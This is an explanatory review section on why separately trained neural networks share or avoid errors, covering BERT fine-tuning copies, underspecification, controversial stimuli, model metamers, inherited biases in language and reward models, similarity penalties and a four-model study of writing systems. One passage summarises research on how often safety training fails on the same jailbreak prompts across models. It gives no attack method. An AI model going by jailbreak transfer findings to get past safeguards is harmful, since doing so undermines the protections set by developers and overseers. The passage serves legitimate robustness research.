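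On the standard test of 9,815 sentence pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the sentence pairs. Since each copy was wrong about 16 percent of the time, two copies must both have been wrong on at least 12.5 percent of the sentence pairs, compared with 2.6 percent if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was therefore at least 0.74. All 100 copies were wrong on the same 526 sentence pairs, about a third of a typical copy's errors. McCoy and colleagues note that some of those sentence pairs are arguably mislabeled, so wrong labels account for part of the overlap.

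The second test targeted shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. A model that uses this shortcut will wrongly answer that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the copies' accuracy in percent on four kinds of sentence pair where a shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 50 percent.

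| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 0 | 3 | 0 |

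In the first two rows, the copies differ enough for one to be a useful check on another. The worst copy got every subject-object swap wrong, and the best would have caught about two thirds of those errors. In the last two rows, every copy fails almost every time. Any two copies fail together on at least 92 percent of the passive sentences, so consulting all 100 would hardly help. Copies with the same pretrained weights and training data therefore failed together on some constructions and separately on others.

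McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit the data equally well, and that chance determines which one a run reaches. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues (2022) showed that the copies that used syntax and those that used the shortcut lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of possible weights where one can move from one network to another while the training loss stays low. So the two groups differed internally, but accuracy on the standard test did not show it. Similarity scores may detect some of this difference, since Ding and colleagues' scores for fine-tuned BERT models, computed on ordinary sentences, partly tracked accuracy on misleading ones.

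### When a shortcut is optional

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why separately trained networks learn the same misleading features in some cases but not in others.

A failure is structural if a model must use a misleading feature to reach the best possible accuracy on data like its training data. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored lower. Two networks trained on such photographs should both rely on the ink and make errors when it is missing.

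In other cases the training data do not settle which features to use. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do about equally well on data like the training data. If *R<sub>P</sub>*(*f*) is the expected loss of model *f* on such data, these models form the set

$$\mathcal{F}^*=\left\{f:\;R_P(f)\le\min_g R_P(g)+\epsilon\right\}$$

for some small *ε*. Ears and texture both identified almost every dry animal, so networks A and B are both in this set. An ordinary test can't tell its members apart, and something as arbitrary as the random seed may determine which one a developer gets.

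To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same system several times, varying only choices that leave ordinary test accuracy unchanged. They then ran stress tests, such as measuring accuracy separately for different groups of people or on images from a different instrument. If some copies got much worse than others, the training procedure was underspecified, whereas an equal drop in every copy could have a structural cause. They found signs of underspecification in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

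In these terms, the BERT copies' failures on swapped subjects and objects look underspecified. Their failures on passives may be structural, because none of the hundred training runs produced a copy that avoided them. But a solution that handles passives may also exist and be very hard for training to find.

Underspecification also makes averages over many models misleading. Suppose the seed determines, with even odds, whether a network relies on ears or texture. In a quarter of pairs, both networks rely on texture and fail together on wet animals, while the other pairs never do. The average rate of shared failure doesn't describe any of these pairs, so anyone who relies on two particular networks has to test those two.

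### Inputs built to separate models

Stress tests require a guess about where models might differ. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoided the guess by constructing images on which two chosen models disagree. To get an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase the score

$$c(x)=\min\left\{p_A(7\mid x),\;1-p_A(3\mid x),\;p_B(3\mid x),\;1-p_B(7\mid x)\right\}$$

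where *p<sub>A</sub>*(7 | *x*) is the probability that model A gives to a 7 being in image *x*. If A gives 0.90 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, and B gives 0.80 to a 3 and 0.10 to a 7, the score is 0.80. Because the score is the smallest of the four numbers, it is high only if both models are confident and they disagree. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

They did this for all 36 pairs of nine models that recognise handwritten digits, and for pairs of seven models that classify small photographs. When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people, yet the models confidently classified them as different digits, for example a 7 and a 3, so both were wrong in different ways. A model also trained on images without digits still made such errors.

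Results changed when one of the models was generative, meaning it learns what images of each digit look like instead of only how to tell digits apart. The constructed image was then almost always a recognisable digit, which the generative model had usually identified correctly. Thirty people judged 720 of the constructed images and 100 ordinary test images. A generative model predicted their judgments best over the whole set, but the ordinary classifiers did better on the test images alone.

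This method can't find shared errors. An adversarial image that fools both models in the same way gets a low score because the models agree. The method also shows only that a disagreement exists, not how often one would occur in practice. The models differed in design and training, and there was only one trained copy of each, so the results don't show how much copies of the same design would differ. Golan and colleagues mention that one could also search large collections of natural images for controversial cases, which would be more informative about ordinary use.

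A related method starts from a representation instead of an output. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, constructed the equivalent for neural networks. They take a natural image *x* and the activations *f*(*x*) that it produces at some layer. Starting from noise, they then adjust a second image until its activations are nearly the same:

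$$x'=\arg\min_{z}\lVert f(z)-f(x)\rVert$$

Suppose an input *x*′ produces nearly the same activations as *x* at some layer of a network. If the network classifies *x*, a photograph of a dog, as a dog, it also classifies *x*′ as a dog, because all later layers receive nearly the same input. But *x*′ can differ from *x* in everything the network has discarded by that layer. A second network that discards the same information should also classify *x*′ as a dog.

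Models that match on test data usually don't recognise each other's metamers, which are images synthesised to produce nearly the same activations in a model as a natural image does. Feather and colleagues made metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, and other image models generally failed to recognise them. Metamers from self-supervised networks gave similar results. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were significantly easier for other models to recognise, which fits the earlier evidence from Klabunde and colleagues that robust networks rely on similar features. Feather and colleagues conclude that each standard network ignores some differences between images that other networks detect, and that adversarial training makes networks less idiosyncratic in this way.

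People were also mostly unable to recognise the late-layer metamers of standard networks, many of which look like noise. A network that classifies one of its own metamers as a dog is therefore arguably making an error, and other networks tend not to share it. Adversarial images can fool many networks at once because they change something that several networks use. A metamer can change anything that one network is insensitive to, and networks that use the same features can still be insensitive to different things.

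Natural photographs rarely expose these differences, because they don't include noise that happens to activate a network the way a photograph of a dog does. Two networks can therefore have a high similarity score on photographs and still behave very differently on metamers. For the same reason, we can learn little from metamers about how often two networks would disagree on photographs.

### Language models with a shared base

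BERT and the image models above are much smaller than current language models, but developers still build many models from a few pretrained ones. More recent studies have examined which of these models' failures come from the shared base model and which depend on later training.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, examined 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate. For each bias, they compared a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers to prompts meant to trigger the bias. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, using three random seeds per combination. This let them test whether models with the same base had similar biases, as expected if biases come from pretraining, or whether models with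 the same instructions did, as expected if biases come from the instructions.

The base model affected biases more than the instructions did. Across all 32 biases, models with the same base were on average 11 percent closer to each other than models with different bases, compared with 4 percent for models with the same instructions and about 1 percent for random groups. These differences are modest, so even models with the same base had quite varied biases. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

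Itzhak and colleagues used a fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of added weights, which may have helped preserve the base models' biases. But they found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. A larger limitation is that OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and training data, so the experiment can't show which aspect of a base model causes its biases.

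Models can also inherit preferences from the pretrained model they were built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models, which score possible replies so that developers can train chatbots to give better ones. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Meta's Llama gave them to words about individual achievement and freedom.

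Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, and the difference remained. It also appeared in the base models' word probabilities before any reward training. Nobody can say which word is right, so this isn't a shared error in the usual sense. But two reward models with the same base may overrate the same replies, even if different companies fine-tuned them on different data.

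In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 150 models with one billion parameters each. The prompts on which the safeguards failed correlated at 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. Sharing a pretraining run therefore made failures almost identical, while sharing only the pretraining data made them only slightly more similar than those of models pretrained on different data.

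This seems to conflict with the BERT result, where changing the fine-tuning seed was enough to make models fail differently. The difference may be due to what the later training covered. BERT could fit its fine-tuning examples using either syntax or a shortcut, so small random differences could determine which one a run learned. The safety training included many examples of the behaviour that the researchers then tested, so chance had less influence. If this explanation is right, models with the same base should differ most on behaviour that their later training doesn't cover. No one appears to have tested this directly.

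These studies compared outputs, so they don't show whether models with the same base fail alike because their representations are alike. Models with the same base also share a tokeniser, an architecture and everything they memorised in pretraining. But the safety result does weaken the explanation that pretraining data alone determines which failures models share, because separate runs on the same data matched less closely than copies of one run.

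Separate pretraining runs also differ more on some words than on others. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that such models give to each token. The models became more alike early in training, then rapidly diverged, and later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The models converged more reliably on frequent words and on function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. This matches evidence that models' representations of rare words overlap less. Separately pretrained models may therefore be most likely to make different errors on rare names and technical terms, although two models can assign different probabilities to a word and still choose the same word.

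## Whether shared representations cause shared errors

To find out what causes models to fail together, researchers have to change one factor, keep the others fixed and count the shared errors again.

### Three causal accounts

On the *representation account*, similar training data lead two networks to form similar representations, which cause the same errors. For example, suppose two networks learned to recognise foxes by snow, and both mistake a dog in the snow for a fox. If one had relied on ears instead, it would not share this error.

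On the *data account*, the training data produce similar representations and shared errors separately. Suppose someone labelled every German shepherd in the training set "fox". Any network that fits those labels will call shepherds foxes, whether it recognises them by their ears, their fur or their tails. Two such networks may well have similar representations, but they would make the same error even if their representations differed.

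On the *input account*, networks share errors because of the test inputs. If a bush hides everything but an animal's tail, no network can tell what the animal is, and many will make the same wrong guess.

For numerical predictions, the input account has an exact form. Suppose several models predict house prices from the same facts. Part of each price depends on things that the facts leave out, such as a bidding war, so every model misses that part. If it has variance *σ*², and each model also makes its own independent mistakes with variance *τ*², the correlation between two models' errors is

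$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

When *σ*² is three times *τ*², the correlation is 0.75, even though the models' own mistakes are unrelated. The correlation approaches 1 as the models improve, because *τ*² shrinks and *σ*² does not. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained models ranging from linear regression to neural networks on Californian house prices and found that every pair's errors were positively correlated. Unexplained variation in the prices could account for much of this correlation.

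Every network computes its answers from its own activations, so in a trivial sense all errors pass through a representation. The accounts disagree about whether the *similarity* between two networks' representations makes a difference. They predict different results for two experiments that keep accuracy fixed:

| Account | Push representations apart, keep the data | Change the data, keep representations similar |
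|---|---|---|
| Representation | Fewer shared errors | Little change |
| Data | Little change | Fewer shared errors |
| Input | Little change | Little change |

The experiment in the last column is hard to carry out, because new training data usually change the representations too. Each account may also be right about some errors. If two networks both fail on 100 photographs, and 60 of those are unreadable, changing the representations can remove at most about 40 of the shared failures.

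### From shared data to similar representations

The representation and data accounts both assume that shared training data make representations alike. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, using pairs of small models with the same architecture within each pair. In one set of experiments, they varied how much the two training sets overlapped. In another, they gave both models the same images and varied how much their tasks overlapped. For example, one model might sort photographs by species and the other might sort them into wild animals and pets.

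A later version of the study, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2026), reports that more overlap in data or task generally went with more similar representations. The evidence was clear for models that classify images or text and weaker for models that generate text, such as chatbots. The images were the same throughout, so the effect of the task means that networks' representations are not alike merely because they received the same inputs.

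The 2025 experiments measured CKA but not errors, so they tested only how data affects representations. The later version adds that adversarial attacks transferred more readily between image models with more similar representations. But overlapping data could increase both similarity and transfer, so this association is consistent with either the data or the representations causing the shared errors.

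### Changing how models are trained

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared the errors of 82 image classifiers with those of a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Some classifiers differed from the ResNet-50 only in their random starting point, while others differed in architecture, training objective, training data or settings such as the learning rate. Most comparisons used only models with an accuracy between 74 and 78 percent, so that differences in accuracy would not explain the results.

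The measure was the share of photographs that exactly one of two models classifies correctly. If the models' error rates are fixed, this share rises as joint failures fall. It rose steadily as the differences in training grew, from a new random start to new training data. So models of similar accuracy share fewer errors when their training differs more.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined the predictions of a ResNet-50, which was right on 76.5 percent of photographs, with those of ALIGN, a model trained on images paired with text, which was right on 75.5 percent. The combination was right on 83.4 percent. Combining two models helps most when each is more confident than the other on the photographs that it alone gets right, and this happened more as the models' training methods differed more. CLIP, a model similar to ALIGN, did better than the ResNet-50 on man-made things and worse on nature.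 Adding only models with accuracy below 78 percent to a model with 82.9 percent accuracy raised the combined accuracy to 86.7 percent.

This is strong evidence against the input account as a full explanation. If most shared errors came from unreadable photographs, changing the training method at the same accuracy should hardly affect those errors. But the experiment can't distinguish between the other two accounts. The pairs with the fewest shared errors tended to differ in both objective and data, and only two of the 82 models differed from the ResNet-50 in objective alone. ALIGN also classified the photographs without any training on ImageNet's labels, so its readout differed too.

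Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that differently trained models encode partly different features. A new classifier trained on the joined representations of several models reached 91.4 percent on another image dataset, compared with 90.7 percent for the best single model. The gain is small, however, and it doesn't show that these differences in features caused the models' different errors.

Li, Sarna and Lin trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 images from CIFAR-10. The errors of two convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in an image, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of logistic regression, tree-based models and simpler neural networks. All the models had the same training and test images, so the data cannot fully determine which errors models share. The researchers did not match the models' accuracies, so the comparison is rough, and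 they did not measure representations.

### Forcing two networks apart

Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, came closest to the experiment that the three accounts require. They trained one ResNet-34 network in the usual way to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, then trained a second on the same data with a penalty for resembling the first.

At a chosen layer, let *z<sub>T</sub>* be the trained network's activations and *z<sub>U</sub>* the new network's. A linear map *P* tries to predict *z<sub>U</sub>* from *z<sub>T</sub>*, and *S* measures how well it succeeds. In the main experiments, *S* is roughly the share of variance in the new network's activations that the prediction explains. Training pursues two opposing goals:

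$$\min_{U}\;\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,y)+\lambda\,S(z_U,Pz_T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{P}\;-S(z_U,Pz_T)$$

CE is the usual classification loss, which is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Training keeps improving the map's predictions while pushing the new network to classify correctly and stay unpredictable. Because *P* can recombine the first network's neurons freely, learning the same features in a different order does not reduce the new network's penalty.

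The penalty made representations in the middle of the network almost completely dissimilar by CKA, though early and late layers remained more alike. The table shows the effect on pairs of networks, with *λ* = 1. The error consistency is the chance-corrected measure described earlier, and the last column gives the accuracy of the two networks' combined predictions:

| Penalised layer | Second network's accuracy (%) | Error consistency | Combined accuracy (%) |
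|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 0.520 | 95.44 |
| 1 | 94.4 | 0.456 | 95.58 |
| 3 | 94.3 | 0.455 | 95.54 |
| 8 | 94.4 | 0.454 | 95.57 |
| 13 | 94.6 | 0.444 | 95.75 |

Error consistency fell by 0.06 to 0.08, several times the variation between runs. The small loss of accuracy cannot explain the drop. In the worst case, layer 3, error consistency would still be about 0.50 even if all of the second network's extra errors fell on photographs that the first network classified correctly.

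The penalty reduced joint failures only modestly. If the first network is as accurate as an ordinary one, both networks fail on about 2.9 percent of photographs without the penalty and 2.5 to 2.7 percent with it, a reduction of about a tenth. Independent networks would both fail on only 0.3 percent. When both networks were wrong, they chose the same wrong label about 76 percent of the time without the penalty and 73 or 74 percent with it, a difference within the variation between runs.

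Combined accuracy rose by 0.10 to 0.31 percentage points, or 10 to 31 of the 10,000 test photographs. For every layer except the thirteenth, the increase was about the size of the variation between runs. With five networks instead of two, combined accuracy rose from 95.94 percent to between 95.98 and 96.13 percent.

Shared errors fell even though the data and architecture stayed the same and accuracy barely changed. Neither the data account nor the input account predicts this, so the experiment is the best evidence that similar representations cause some shared errors. It is less clear why so many shared errors remained. They may come from the data or the photographs, as the other two accounts hold, or the penalty may not have affected the representations that matter for these errors. Similarity increased again in later layers, so the two readouts still received fairly similar representations.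 Wald and colleagues note that a network's last features have to encode the classes, which limits how different two accurate networks can be at that point. The penalty also covers only what a linear map can predict, so the second network could have kept some of the same information in a nonlinear form.

The choice of similarity score also mattered. In further runs with *λ* = 1, the penalty on predictability lowered error consistency to between 0.40 and 0.45, while a penalty on CKA lowered it only to between 0.47 and 0.50. A network may be able to reduce its CKA by changing directions that vary a lot but hardly affect its answers, like brightness in the earlier example.

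Another set of runs shows why accuracy has to stay fixed. With a heavy penalty on the correlation between activations at the first layer, error consistency fell to 0.02, close to the value expected of independent errors, but the second network's accuracy also fell, to an average of 37 percent.

Even where accuracy held up, the extra loss term may have reduced shared errors simply by changing the course of training. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that many kinds of change in training make errors less alike. A control could penalize similarity to something irrelevant, such as the activations of a network trained on a different task, with the same strength. If shared errors fell just as much, the disruption to training would be responsible rather than the dissimilarity between the models' representations.

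How closely two networks' outputs match also depends on their readouts. Klabunde and colleagues increased the agreement between robust networks by retraining only the readouts.

### The requirement of equal capability

Goel and colleagues objected to causal claims of this kind. To show that similarity has an effect, researchers would have to make a model less similar to another while keeping it equally capable, which is hard because capability and similarity tend to rise together.

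Wald and colleagues largely meet this requirement for small image classifiers. Their penalty reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also compared models of equal accuracy, but chose them from a collection whose models differed in many ways, so they did not isolate the effect of similarity.

Equal accuracy on one test still doesn't guarantee equal capability, as the hundred copies of BERT showed. A penalised network might have lost an ability that the CIFAR-10 test doesn't require. The problem is much larger for language models, which people use for thousands of tasks. Two models could match on a mathematics benchmark but differ in their knowledge of law, and any change in their shared errors on legal questions could then come from that difference.

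No one appears to have made two language models' representations less similar and then counted the ordinary mistakes they share. The closest work is *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, which linked similar representations to shared weaknesses in the safeguards of 20 open models.

Repeating the experiment with two full pretraining runs would be expensive. A cheaper version could fine-tune two copies of a small model on the same examples and penalise one copy for having internal representations similar to the other's. Researchers would compare shared errors at several penalty strengths, using only versions that perform equally well on a broad set of tasks. This would not test errors that both copies acquired in pretraining and that fine-tuning does not affect, so a null result would be weak evidence about models pretrained separately.

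### Four models and 300 writing systems

Without such experiments, researchers have to infer the cause from the errors themselves. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models from different companies ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the Adlam script runs from right to left. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and their accuracy ranged from 74.5 to 81.5 percent.

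All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 items. Given each model's accuracy on each of the ten questions, independent errors would produce only about 20 such items. (That the four wrong answers also match means nothing here, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.)

Fukui attributes the shared errors to what has been written about scripts. The four models come from competing companies and differ in design, but all were trained on text from the web. That text often describes scripts such as Hebrew and Arabic as sacred and says little about the everyday use of lesser-known ones. A model might therefore classify an unfamiliar script as religious. Of the 172 shared errors, 75 were "yes" answers to the question of whether a script is used for religion.

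Errors in the answer key weaken this evidence. The models had to say whether a script is *used* for religion, but Fukui defends some of the key's "no" entries by arguing that the script is not *primarily* religious. Two of these entries are for the Mongolian and Manchu scripts, which Fukui acknowledges people have used extensively to copy Buddhist scriptures, so "yes" is the correct answer to the question as asked. The key also lists Arabic and hiragana as not using diacritics, although Arabic marks short vowels with them and hiragana uses them to distinguish *ga* from *ka*. The four models agree on items like these because their answers are correct.

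Fukui repeated the analysis without the religion question. This left 97 shared errors, and in 62 of them the models still credited a script with a property that it lacks according to the key. But the diacritics question accounts for about 18 of the 97, and the two questions about the direction of writing account for about 24. Fukui grants that the coding of these features may also be disputable and suggests that specialists recode them.

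The other main evidence is how strongly the models' errors correlate across the ten questions. For each question, Fukui calculated how far each model's rates of wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers departed from what guessing would produce. These departures correlated between models at 0.86 to 0.98. With only ten data points, a few badly worded questions or doubtful answer-key entries could produce much of this correlation, because they affect every model equally. The models agreed much less on which scripts they knew well, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.58 across the 300 scripts. If gaps in the record of particular scripts were the main cause of the shared errors, one would expect more agreement about scripts. A general tendency to say "yes" to certain questions fits the pattern at least as well.

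Fukui examined neither the models' training data nor their representations. The study's statistical analysis tests a path from imperial conquest, through numbers of speakers and the amount of text on the web, to how efficiently models split a script into tokens. It does not measure whether models answer questions about the script correctly, and its most conservative confidence interval includes zero.

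The explanation may still be right, and researchers could test it with a model whose training text is public. They could count how often that text connects each script with religion, then use an answer key corrected by specialists to check whether the model wrongly answers "yes" more often for scripts with a stronger connection. A positive result would be evidence that the data contribute to the errors, but would not show how. Two models might each repeat claims from the training text about a script, or both might represent any unfamiliar script as similar to Hebrew and Arabic. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could alter one model's representation of a script so that it no longer resembles those of the well-known sacred scripts, then ask the question again.
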